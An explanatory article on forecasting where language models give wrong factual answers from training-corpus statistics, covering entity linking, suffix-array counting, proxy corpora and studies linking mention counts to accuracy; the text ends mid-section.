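# Predicting where a language model will fail from statistics of its training corpus

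## What does it mean to predict a model's failures from its training data?

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text how to continue a piece of writing. People use these models to look up facts, and some of the answers are false. Predicting these failures from training data means using the text a model learned from to estimate where its answers will be wrong, mainly by counting how often the text mentions particular people, places and things.

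A great many web pages name *Titanic* and its director, James Cameron, together. *Polish-Russian War*, by the Polish director Xawery Żuławski, appears far less often in the kind of text that models learn from. Someone who knew only this would expect a model asked who directed each film to get the second one wrong. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that made this mistake when asked for the mother of the film's director. Answering from memory, it named Igor Maslennikov as the director and Natalia Maslennikova as his mother. The correct answer is Małgorzata Braunek.

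### From text to answers

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, consists of repeatedly predicting text from its context. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes the steps. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Each page that links *Titanic* to Cameron adjusts the parameters in the same direction, and a film with only three such pages gets only three such adjustments. This is the intuition behind counting, but whether the counts actually drive accuracy is an empirical question.

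A model's training corpus is the text it learns from in pretraining. Much of it usually comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of billions of web pages, and developers add code, books, academic papers and Wikipedia (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). Collection stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Anything newer has a count of zero in the corpus, which trivially predicts that the model will not know about it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) reports that the full training data of one model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct from the research institute Ai2, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. About 99% of those tokens come from pretraining. The last stages, which teach the model to follow instructions and to answer in ways people prefer, add only 1.6 billion tokens, but they may matter a good deal for how the model behaves when it does not know something.

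Most of this research deals with facts that can be written as triples. A fact triple joins two terms by a relation, such as (*Titanic*, director, James Cameron). The terms are usually entities, meaning named people, places, organisations, works or things. A template turns the triple into a question. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) puts the subject of the triple into the slot in "Who was the director of ...?" and accepts any object that completes a true triple. The question is closed-book if the model must answer from memory, without documents or search. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) formally defines what it means for a model to know a fact. A model F has mastered the triple (s, r, o) if F(q) = o for every wording q of the subject and relation, where o can be any accepted form of the object. For example, "Cupertino" and "Cupertino,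 California" are both correct answers to where Apple has its headquarters. Nobody can try every wording, so the paper tests twenty templates for each type of relation.

A model that lacks a fact can fail by admitting that it is unsure or by hallucinating, which means producing a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by scoring every answer as correct, hallucinated or missing. If a model answers 60 questions in 100 correctly, gets 25 wrong and declines 15, a forecast of 40 failures matches its accuracy but would overstate its hallucinations by 15. Sun and colleagues suspect that later training stages explain why some models decline where others hallucinate, and the corpus that forecasters usually count doesn't include those stages. They also point out that a model can state a falsehood even when it has stored the fact,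 and low corpus counts don't predict that kind of failure.

### The long tail

Failures from missing knowledge matter because facts are mentioned so unevenly that many are rare. This unevenness is usually described by Zipf's law, an empirical regularity best known from word frequencies. Under Zipf's law, the nth most common item appears about 1/n as often as the most common one.

Suppose a corpus mentions a million films and the most popular one appears a million times. Under Zipf's law, the second most popular film appears 500,000 times, the thousandth 1,000 times and the hundred-thousandth ten times. The films have about 14.4 million mentions in total, and the top ten account for 2.9 million of them. The bottom 900,000 films account for 2.3 million, an average of between two and three each. After rounding to whole numbers, about a third of the million films appear exactly once. The long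 tail is the large number of entities and facts that, like these films, have only a few mentions each.

Real popularity can be more lopsided than in the invented corpus. Sun and colleagues ranked the titles in the film database IMDb by user votes. The top 767 titles, about 0.01% of the total, received a third of all votes. The bottom 7.5 million, or 99.94%, also received a third, whereas in the invented corpus the last third of the mentions is spread over 99.2% of the films. Votes measure audience interest and are only a rough guide to how often a corpus mentions a film, but the two distributions have a similar shape. With popularity this uneven, a benchmark that draws its questions from what people commonly ask will mostly cover well-known entities, and a model can score well on it even if it can answer almost no questions about most of the entities in its training corpus.

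### When a forecast happens

A data-side forecast predicts a model's failures from its training corpus, without running the model. The alternative is a model-side signal, a sign of likely error that comes from the model itself, such as the probability it gives its own answer. A forecast can be made at four different times, and the timing determines what can be counted and what can still be changed in response.

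A forecast made before training can use only the corpus and the planned model size. The reason to forecast this early is to save money. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* puts the cost of a single pretraining run at up to hundreds of millions of dollars, and a developer who learns in advance that the corpus contains little text about some subject can add more instead of training twice.

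After training a model and before releasing it, its developer can test it. With a few thousand questions, the developer can measure how the model's accuracy varies with the training-data counts, then use the counts to predict its accuracy on untested questions. The aim is to map what *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls a validity envelope, the conditions under which a system will predictably work. An unreliable system can still be useful to someone who knows those conditions.

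Before it answers, a system has only the user's question. If the question asks who directed *Polish-Russian War*, the system can look up the film's entity frequency, meaning how often the corpus mentions it. But the question doesn't name the director, so the system can't look up the co-occurrence count of the film and its director, which is the number of documents or passages in which both appear. Researchers who grade a benchmark have the answer and can count the pair. Even if co-occurrence is strongly related to accuracy on a benchmark, it may therefore be no help to a live system before it answers. *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses only the subject and the relation because both are in the question.

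After the model answers, but before anyone relies on the answer, the second name is available too, though it may be wrong. Min and colleagues use both of these last two moments. For the Polish film, the title's low count triggers a search before the model writes anything, and the search leads it to the right director. The model then writes that his mother is Anna Żuławski. The director's name and hers never appear together in the corpus, and that zero count triggers a second search, which finds Małgorzata Braunek. This second step is strictly a check on a claim the model has already made, but its evidence still comes from the corpus. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* observes that judging an output is easier than anticipating one. However, judging may come too late where running the system is itself costly or risky.

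A published forecast may only describe errors that have already happened. A researcher can train a model, test it, and fit a curve relating counts from the training data to accuracy. That curve becomes a prediction only when the researcher applies it, unchanged, to questions or a model that weren't used to fit it.

### What a forecast is about

A prediction can cover a model's average accuracy on a group of questions, whether its answer to one question will be correct, or whether one claim in a text it has written is correct. A developer choosing what to add to a corpus can work with averages. A system deciding whether to search needs a prediction for each question, and someone checking a biography written by a model needs one for each sentence.

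Success at one of these does not imply success at another. Chang and Bergen note that average performance on broad benchmarks is fairly consistent for a given model size and design, while responses to specific inputs are not. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%. One fails on winding roads, so a passenger can tell beforehand which trips to avoid. Another's failures follow no simple pattern in the road or the fog, and a passenger can't use its average to plan a particular trip.

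Identifying a question that a model may get wrong is also different from identifying a false answer. The entity frequency of *Polish-Russian War* is the same whether the model names Żuławski or Maslennikov, so it can be used to flag the question as risky but not to distinguish the true answer from the false one.

### Three measures

We can define the measures researchers use to judge forecasts with an invented example of forty questions about films, grouped by how often the corpus mentions each film.

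| Mentions of the film | Questions | Right answers | Actual accuracy | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 10 to 999 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 to 99,999 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 or more | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. For the four groups, the gaps are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.02, and dividing by four gives 0.005. The square root, about 0.07, is on the same scale as accuracy, so the forecast typically misses a group's accuracy by about seven percentage points.

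R², the share of variation explained, compares the forecast with a lazy alternative that predicts the overall mean every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

The mean accuracy here is 0.5. The groups differ from it by 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the squares of these differences sum to 0.20, so R² = 1 − 0.02/0.20 = 0.90. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than always predicting the mean scores 0. A straight line fitted by least squares cannot score below 0 on the data it was fitted to, but R² can be negative on new data. If the forecast had run backwards, from 0.8 for the rarest films to 0.2 for the most famous, R² would have been −3.

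The same forecast does much worse on single questions, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In the rarest group, where the forecast is 0.3, each right answer contributes (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 to the squared error and each wrong one 0.09. Over all forty questions the mean squared error is 0.205, only slightly better than the 0.25 from a constant guess of 0.5, and R² drops from 0.90 to 0.18. The model and the forecast are unchanged, but grouping had averaged out the differences between questions with similar counts, and those differences are most of what a single-question forecast has to predict. Some of the remaining error may be impossible for any forecast to remove. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, even a forecast of exactly 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21.

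AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a score ranks answers by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two wrong answers have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers have 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, three are ordered correctly, and only the pair with 0.4 and 0.6 is not. The AUROC is therefore 3/4, or 0.75. The forty questions in the table also give 0.75, with ties counting as half. Halving every risk score would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the forecast error rate far too low, so a score can rank questions well and still be useless for estimating how many answers will be wrong.

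### Who can count

All of this requires access to the training corpus, which outsiders lack for most models. Barolo sorts models by what their makers disclose. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually share little beyond a cutoff date, a rough size and the main sources. Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 3 and DeepSeek R1 have public weights, so anyone with the hardware can run them and measure model-side signals, but the weights don't list the training documents. Open-data models, whose training corpus anyone can inspect, are rare; the OLMo 2 family is one example. Outsiders can make a data-side forecast from the actual corpus only for these models. For the others, they need a proxy corpus, which is an open body of text or some outside measure of popularity used in place of the undisclosed corpus.

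## How are entities and facts counted, and what if the corpus is secret?

The simplest way to measure an entity's frequency in an open corpus is to search for its name, but this counts some pages that it shouldn't and misses others. "Titanic" appears in pages about both the film and the ship, and a page about the film's director may call him "Cameron", "he" or "the Canadian filmmaker". These errors hardly matter for a famous entity, but if an entity has only five mentions, two errors can change the count by 40%.

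### Entity linking

Entity linking is the most careful method. A program called a linker matches each name in the corpus to an entry in a catalogue such as Wikipedia, using the surrounding words to decide, for example, whether "Titanic" means the film or the ship. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) applied a linker called DBpedia Spotlight to five corpora, among them The Pile, an 825 GB collection of mostly English text from 22 sources. Storing the linked entities for each document made it quick to count how many documents mention one entity or two together.

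Linking is slow. Processing 2.1 TB of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, put the corpus of Ai2's OLMo 3 models at about 27 TB, which would take the same machine about nine months. Linking only a sample is faster. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, linked a random 10% of OLMo 2's training documents. That is enough for an entity that appears in 10,000 documents, but an entity that appears in only seven has a 48% chance of being absent from the sample.

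*LLMAEL* (2024) points out that linkers also make more mistakes on rare entities, because they have seen few examples of them. Counts are therefore least reliable for rare entities, where forecasters need them most. A count of zero could mean that the corpus never mentions the entity or that the linker failed to recognise it. Nishida and colleagues dropped all such cases. For The Pile, this left 4,284 of their 30,560 combinations of a fact and a name for its subject.

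### Searching for exact text

String search looks for the characters themselves, without using the catalogue. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) made ten large corpora searchable with Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine. Elasticsearch uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, like the index of a book. To find the documents that mention both Poland and Warsaw, the engine selects those that appear on both words' lists.

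For exact phrases of any length, a suffix array is faster. A suffix is the stretch of text from some word to the end, so a text of nine words has nine suffixes. Take "Warsaw is in Poland and Lublin is in Poland", and number the words from 1 to 9. Sorting the suffixes alphabetically gives this table:

| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | and Lublin is in Poland |
| 2 | 8 | in Poland |
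| 3 | 3 | in Poland and Lublin is in Poland |
| 4 | 7 | is in Poland |
| 5 | 2 | is in Poland and Lublin is in Poland |
| 6 | 6 | Lublin is in Poland |
| 7 | 9 | Poland |
| 8 | 4 | Poland and Lublin is in Poland |
| 9 | 1 | Warsaw is in Poland and Lublin is in Poland |

The suffix array is the middle column: 5, 8, 3, 7, 2, 6, 9, 4, 1. Sorting puts all suffixes that begin with the same phrase next to each other. To count "in Poland", a program starts at the middle row, row 5. That suffix begins with "is", which comes after "in" in the alphabet, so any match must be higher up. The program keeps halving the remaining rows until it reaches the first match, row 2. A second search finds the last match, row 3, so the count is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.

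Searching a suffix array for a corpus of 4 trillion tokens takes only about 42 halvings. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for corpora of up to 3 trillion tokens. Their system counts a phrase in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus in under 20 milliseconds on average. It stores each token in two bytes and each starting position in five, so OLMo 2's 4 trillion tokens need 28 TB of disk at seven bytes per token. Min and colleagues give the same figure, and put the time to build the index at about 100 hours on 128 processors. The finished index can answer any number of queries from disk, with about 300 MB of memory and no graphics processors.

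*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the index to 44% of the size of the text by storing the text in a different order. The new order lists the word just before each suffix in the table above, from top to bottom: Poland, is, is, Lublin, Warsaw, and, in, in, followed by an end marker because nothing precedes the first word. (The real system does this with bytes instead of words.) Repeated words end up side by side, which makes the list easy to compress, and a program can still reconstruct the original text from it. The program can also recompute most of the suffix array, so the index keeps only every 32nd entry. Counting is slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds for a short string and as long as 25 seconds for a very long one. Min and colleagues estimate that a compressed index for OLMo 2 would need about 4 TB. This is probably too low, because Xu and colleagues needed 7.5 TB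 for DCLM-baseline, the web text that makes up most of OLMo 2's corpus.

*OLMoTrace* uses Infini-gram to search a model's training data for text the model has written. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the steps with a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. The tool splits the biography into tokens and, starting from each word, finds the longest run of tokens that appears verbatim in the training data. It adjusts runs that break off inside a word and discards any that lie within a longer run. Dion's date of birth and birthplace fall into different runs, so the matches don't show that any document gives both. A false biography could also consist entirely of runs that appear somewhere in the data.

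String search also works for questions that have no entity to link, such as who said "I think, therefore I am". Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, counted runs of one to five tokens in RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. One of their questions asks who wrote the *Communist Manifesto*. The word "Manifesto", which is three tokens ("Man", "if" and "esto"), appears about 1.6 million times, but that count includes mentions of other manifestos. To get more meaningful counts, they also had a language model pick out key phrases such as "Communist Manifesto" and searched for several spellings of each.

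### From names to facts

No index lists facts, so researchers count how often a fact's subject and object co-occur. The count depends on whether they look within a document, a paragraph or a window of a fixed number of tokens. If a long history of Europe mentions Marie Curie in one chapter and Warsaw, her birthplace, in another, the two co-occur in the same document but not within 1,000 tokens. Min and colleagues used a 1,000-token window, and varying it from 50 to 2,000 tokens changed their search system's accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

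Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted within the fixed-length sequences that a model receives during training rather than within whole documents. Long documents get split across several sequences, and the sequences determine which words the model sees together. Their counts were about 6% lower than document counts and had a correlation of 0.99 with them, so the choice made little difference.

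The count leaves out the relation because its wording varies so much. A scientist may be described as "employed by" a university on one page and as having "worked at" it on another, while both names probably stay the same. Merullo and colleagues cite Elsahar and colleagues, who found that subject and object together are a fairly accurate stand-in for the whole fact, but are more cautious about common-sense relations. For example, a text can teach a model what historians do without "researching history" and "historian" appearing together.

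Two entities can be related in several ways, and co-occurrence counts don't distinguish between them. *Titanic* and Leonardo DiCaprio appear together on many pages, but he didn't direct the film. Min and colleagues examined 385 false sentences from answers that their system got wrong. The system's co-occurrence check had missed 195 of them. In 123 of those, the two entities did appear together in the corpus, but the model had stated the wrong relation. Very common names also appear together by chance, which a measure such as mutual information can correct for.

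### Open corpora and their models

An exact count requires both the corpus and a model trained on it. These are the main pairs that researchers use:

| Corpus | Models trained on it | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-Neo | 300 billion tokens |
| ROOTS | BLOOM | 490 GB for the English part |
| C4 | T5 | 150 billion tokens |
| RedPajama | RedPajama-INCITE | 1.3 trillion tokens |
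| Dolma 1.7 | OLMo 1B and 7B (2024 versions) | 2 trillion tokens |
| OLMo Mix 1124 | OLMo 2 | 4 trillion tokens |
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B | 7.4 trillion tokens |

The labels 1B, 7B and 32B give a model's size in billions of parameters. Token totals depend on how the software splits text into tokens, so published figures for the same corpus differ. For example, Elazar and colleagues report 1.0 trillion tokens for RedPajama, while Liu and colleagues report 1.4 trillion.

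Mozafari and colleagues indexed all of Dolma 3, the largest corpus in the table, with Infini-gram. Indexing took seven days on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each, and the index fills about 50 TB. Smaller models are much easier to study this way. *NanoKnow* (2026) counts answers in the open corpus behind nanochat, a family of small models.

Some apparent pairs of model and corpus are only approximate. RedPajama follows the published recipe for the training data of LLaMA, Meta's first Llama model, but was built without access to the data itself. OpenWebText likewise imitates GPT-2's private corpus. Counts from these corpora are therefore only proxies when used to predict the errors of LLaMA or GPT-2.

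### Where counts go wrong

One entity can have many names, so *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) adds up the counts for "U.S.A.", "United States", "the U.S." and other aliases. Some listed aliases should be left out. The catalogue that Mozafari and colleagues used gives "us" as a name for the United States, and counting it would include every use of the pronoun. They had GPT-4.1 remove all aliases that commonly mean something else. Removing aliases doesn't help when the main name is itself ambiguous. A string search for "Apple" finds both the company and the fruit, and one for *Polish-Russian War* finds both the film and actual wars between the two countries.

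Aliases also affect the model's answers. Nishida and colleagues asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same subject. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but said that Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, was an actor. In a preliminary test on other questions, changing the name turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 23.7% of cases.

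An entity's mentions can be counted under only the name used in the question or under all of its names. Nishida and colleagues compared the two counts using partial correlations, which measure how strongly one count is related to accuracy after removing whatever the other count explains. When the question used the title of the subject's Wikipedia article, the correlation for Pythia-12B was 0.148 for the entity's total count and −0.009 for the count of that name alone. When the question used an alternative name, the correlations were 0.146 and 0.064. The total is the better choice, although the count of an alias adds a little information when the question uses that alias. Counting only the name in the question tends to underestimate how much text about the entity the model was trained on.

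Paraphrase causes undercounting too. A biography may give the subject's full name once and write "she" from then on, so a count in short windows misses most of its facts. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar weakness when it tested *OLMoTrace* on code with changed names. Each new name interrupts the exact match. In passages of more than 15 tokens, the remaining fragments were so short that many documents contained them, and the true source no longer ranked first.

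Names that are spelled the same in several languages have the opposite effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, counted documents in Dolma for facts in 12 languages. "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so the count for the French version of the fact includes English pages. The Chinese names appear almost only in Chinese text. The researchers checked and concluded that this didn't undermine their findings, but the French count is still a poor measure of how much French text on the subject the model saw.

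Duplicates are harder to judge. Elazar and colleagues found that duplicates make up over 60% of the documents in The Pile, largely because its makers deliberately repeated some sources, and about 50% of those in RedPajama. If a developer removed duplicates before training, counts from the original corpus are too high. If not, the model was trained on every copy, though 500 copies of one press release probably teach it less than 500 separate articles. Elazar and colleagues counted documents as duplicates only if their text was identical, so a copy of a press release with a different footer would count as a new document.

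A model may also train on the same corpus more than once. A training run of 6 trillion tokens on a corpus of 4 trillion shows the model each mention 1.5 times on average. Nishida and colleagues note that the OLMo 2 models share one mix of data but differ in how long they trained, so the same count can mean different amounts of exposure. Merullo and colleagues avoid this problem by searching the training sequences in the order the model received them. Their method also gives the count at each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Searching 2 trillion tokens for roughly 10,000 names took about a day on 900 processors.

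The count may also leave out text that the model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues omitted RedPajama's books for copyright reasons. Min and colleagues counted in the corpus for the first stage of OLMo 2's pretraining but tested the finished models, which had gone through later stages of training. If a model learns a fact from instruction data or synthetic text (text generated by another model), it can answer correctly even though the fact's count is zero. Nishida and colleagues avoided this mismatch by testing the OLMo 2 checkpoint from the end of the first stage.

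### Proxies for a secret corpus

Unless the law forces developers to disclose their data, outsiders have to estimate these counts for most commercial models. *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses the proxy that is easiest to obtain, the number of times people have viewed an entity's Wikipedia page. This proxy relies on people writing about the same things they look up. The dates of the views also matter, because interest in a subject such as Greenland can surge after a corpus's cutoff date. Mozafari and colleagues therefore stopped counting views at the end of 2024, when OLMo 3's corpus ends.

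For scientific subjects, the number of scholarly works on a topic could be used instead, assuming the corpus covers research in proportion to how much exists. Paywalls make this doubtful. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses a general list of word frequencies from web pages, Wikipedia and news, to treat open and closed models alike. This assumes that the secret corpus resembles ordinary published text. The list works for countries, whose names are common words, but is less suitable for obscure films.

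Another model's open corpus is the closest substitute, and the only one of these that provides co-occurrence counts. Min and colleagues used OLMo 2's corpus to decide when models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba should search. They assume that large corpora overlap heavily because developers all draw on Common Crawl, Wikipedia and books. This is plausible for well-known facts but less certain for a fact that appears on three web pages, which one developer's filters may keep and another's may discard.

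Mozafari and colleagues compared page views with entity counts in OLMo 3's training data. For each of five entity types, such as people and places, they drew 5,000 entities and kept the 200 with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the entities in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated, averaged 0.755 across types. They conclude that counts are a good proxy for real-world popularity. A forecaster without access to the corpus would instead need page views to be a good proxy for counts.

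For that purpose, the correlation of 0.755 is less impressive than it looks, because the sample has no entities with middling counts. A measure that placed every high-count entity above every low-count one, but ordered each group at random, would score 0.75. Within the groups, the correlation was 0.41 for the popular entities and only 0.10 for the rare ones, and the researchers call page views a questionable signal in the long tail. Correlations are usually lower within a narrow range, so these results don't make page views useless, but page views seem to be much better at separating famous entities from obscure ones than at ranking the obscure ones.

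The researchers also asked the models which of two entities was more popular. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the ranking from these comparisons had a correlation of 0.31 with the counts of rare entities, which is still weak but three times the correlation for page views.

### Estimating counts from inside the model

Merullo and colleagues looked for traces of the counts in a model's internal workings. As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which changes from layer to layer. In "Miles Davis plays the", the model starts from a hidden state s for Miles Davis and arrives at a hidden state o from which it predicts "trumpet". The computation in between is complicated, but for some relations a simple formula comes close to it:

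o ≈ W s + b

Here W is a grid of numbers and b is a list of numbers, and both are the same for every musician. If the formula works well, researchers say the model has a linear representation of the relation.

They computed W and b from eight examples of each relation. F is the model's computation of o from s, and its derivative ∂F/∂s measures how much each number in o changes when a number in s changes slightly. W is the average of this derivative over the eight examples, and b is the average of F(s) − (∂F/∂s)s. They also measured what they call causality, which is how often they could use the formula to edit a hidden state and change the model's prediction as intended. For example, they edited the hidden state for Miles Davis to make the model predict another musician's instrument, such as the guitar.

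They did this for 24 relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. The models were OLMo 7B and 1B, at eight points in training, and GPT-J 6B. A relation's causality correlated at 0.82 with the average co-occurrence count of its subjects and objects, compared with about 0.6 to 0.7 for the counts of subjects or objects alone. Causality was consistently above 0.9 once the average count passed roughly 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B, no matter how early in training the model reached that count. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to be sure.

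These thresholds are averages for whole relations, not the points at which a model learns a fact. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, and causality for that relation was 44%, but OLMo 7B answered 84% of the questions about it correctly after seeing five examples in the prompt.

The researchers then tried the reverse, inferring counts from the model. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to use causality and related measures to predict how often the object of a fact appears in the corpus. They tested it on relations it hadn't seen. For OLMo 7B, about 70% of its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count, and the typical error was a factor of about 8. When the forest used only the model's accuracy and the probability the model assigned to the right answer, the typical error was a factor of about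 67.

In the harder test, the method was fitted on one model and applied unchanged to another whose corpus was treated as secret. The table gives the share of predictions within a factor of ten of the true count.

| What is predicted, and for which model | From linear representations | From answer probabilities and accuracy | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object count, GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
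| Object count, OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Co-occurrence count, GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Co-occurrence count, OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The method clearly captures some information about object counts for GPT-J, but the results for OLMo are much weaker. The high percentages for co-occurrence are misleading, because most of those counts are close to the average and guessing the average does nearly as well. Single predictions can also be far off. For example, Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus, but the method estimated 5,826 with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry.

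A tenfold error would make an entity with 3 mentions indistinguishable from one with 30, and most of the facts in this test are much better known than that. The method also needs the model's weights, so it doesn't work on models available only through a company's servers. Its evidence comes from the model, which makes it a model-side signal rather than a data-side forecast. Anyone who has the weights can also ask the model the questions of interest directly, so inferred counts are probably more useful for finding out what a developer trained on than for predicting errors.

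## Does accuracy follow the counts, and do the counts cause it?

On average, language models answer questions more accurately when the relevant facts appear more often in their training corpus. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) was one of the first large demonstrations of this, relating accuracy to co-occurrence counts for models of up to 176 billion parameters.

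The researchers took their questions from TriviaQA, which contains quiz questions, and Natural Questions, which contains real Google queries. They ran an entity linker over each question and its accepted answers, and used the most common entity among the answers as the answer entity. If the question named several entities, they chose the one that shared the most documents with the answer entity. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the two entities are Dante and Florence, and every document that mentions both counts as relevant.

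Many of the documents counted as relevant don't contain the fact. The researchers read one such document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third held enough information to answer the question, 27% held something useful, and 40% held nothing useful. If those shares hold for all the counted documents, a count of 100 includes about 33 that give the answer.

Each prompt included four solved examples before the question, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. BLOOM-176B correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. Its accuracy therefore rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in the count. The pattern also held for the GPT-Neo models and on Natural Questions. Accuracy also depended on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant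 documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

The frequency of the question entity alone also correlates with accuracy across all questions, but the correlation disappears among questions with fewer than five relevant documents. This is the only count that a system can look up when it has just the question, and it seems to be uninformative for those questions.

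The researchers also estimated how large a model would need to be to answer questions about rare facts. On Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size (R² = 0.98). Extending that line to human accuracy gives more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. The paper's introduction gives 10^15 parameters for "competitive" accuracy, a thousand times fewer. The extrapolation is too long to give a reliable estimate, but it suggests that the model would need to be far larger than any in 2022. Adding more web text of the same kind looked no more promising, because facts that are rare in one corpus tend to be rare in the others. The counts for TriviaQA questions in The Pile, C4, ROOTS and OpenWebText had pairwise rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

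### Eight models and one corpus

BLOOM and GPT-Neo had different corpora and different developers. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) removed these differences in *From Data to Knowledge* by training eight models on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia. The models came in four designs and two sizes, with 172 to 432 million parameters. For each fact, the researchers counted the sentences that named both its subject and its object, under any alias. To test a fact, they gave the model one complete sentence for each candidate answer, such as "The capital of Uganda is Berlin", and took the one it gave the highest probability as its answer.

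The models chose correctly for 26% to 33% of facts that appeared in fewer than 1,024 sentences, and for 79% to 89% of the others. The larger model was more accurate than the smaller one on the rarer facts in all four designs, but on the common facts in only two, so extra size seems to help mainly with rare facts.

The researchers also fitted a curve for the chance of a correct answer to a fact that appears in x sentences:

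p(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

A higher α means that a model learns more from each mention. The best model, which had 360 million parameters and the LLaMA architecture, had an α of 0.120. The formula predicts that it will answer correctly 12% of the time for facts with zero mentions, 34% for ten, 49% for 100 and 62% for 1,000. But its measured accuracy on facts with 1,024 or more mentions was 85%, which the formula predicts only for facts with more than two million mentions. The formula greatly underestimates accuracy on common facts because most of the test facts were rare and had the most influence on the fit.

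### The same facts in twelve languages

Liu and colleagues tested OLMo 7B on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. The logarithm of a fact's count in the training corpus correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it. This correlation was weak after 10,000 training steps but was already 0.95 after 30,000. By 50,000 steps, the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, and it barely improved after that.

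The correlation of 0.93 describes averages over many facts. For single facts, Liu and colleagues looked for the count that best separated those the model recalled from those it didn't. In English the best cutoff was 108 documents, which classified 82% of the facts correctly. Predicting that the model is always right would have been correct for about 80%.

Asking for the same fact in different languages partly controls for difficulty. The capital of France is no more obscure in Arabic than in English, but the Arabic names appear together in far fewer documents. The control is incomplete because the model is also worse at Arabic. It still correctly answered 209 Arabic questions whose counts were below the best cutoff for that language. Liu and colleagues attribute such successes mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. They found that the model's internal representations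 of the Arabic and English versions were more alike for these questions than for rare facts it got wrong. However, many of these questions have only a few possible answers, such as which continent a place is on, so some of the successes could be lucky guesses.

### A formula for size and topic

The broadest recent study covers 38 models, including several whose corpora are secret. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and received 8,913 references. A service called SourceVerify checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier against publication databases. A language model then judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. Multiplying the two scores gives each reference a quality score between 0 and 1.

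The researchers fitted a formula to the results of 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and stands in for the amount of text about the topic in the training corpora. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For an 8-billion-parameter model and climate change, with S at 1.2 million, the sum in the brackets is 1.34 + 2.80 − 5.19 = −1.05, which σ turns into 0.26. The table gives the formula's predictions for three topics and three model sizes.

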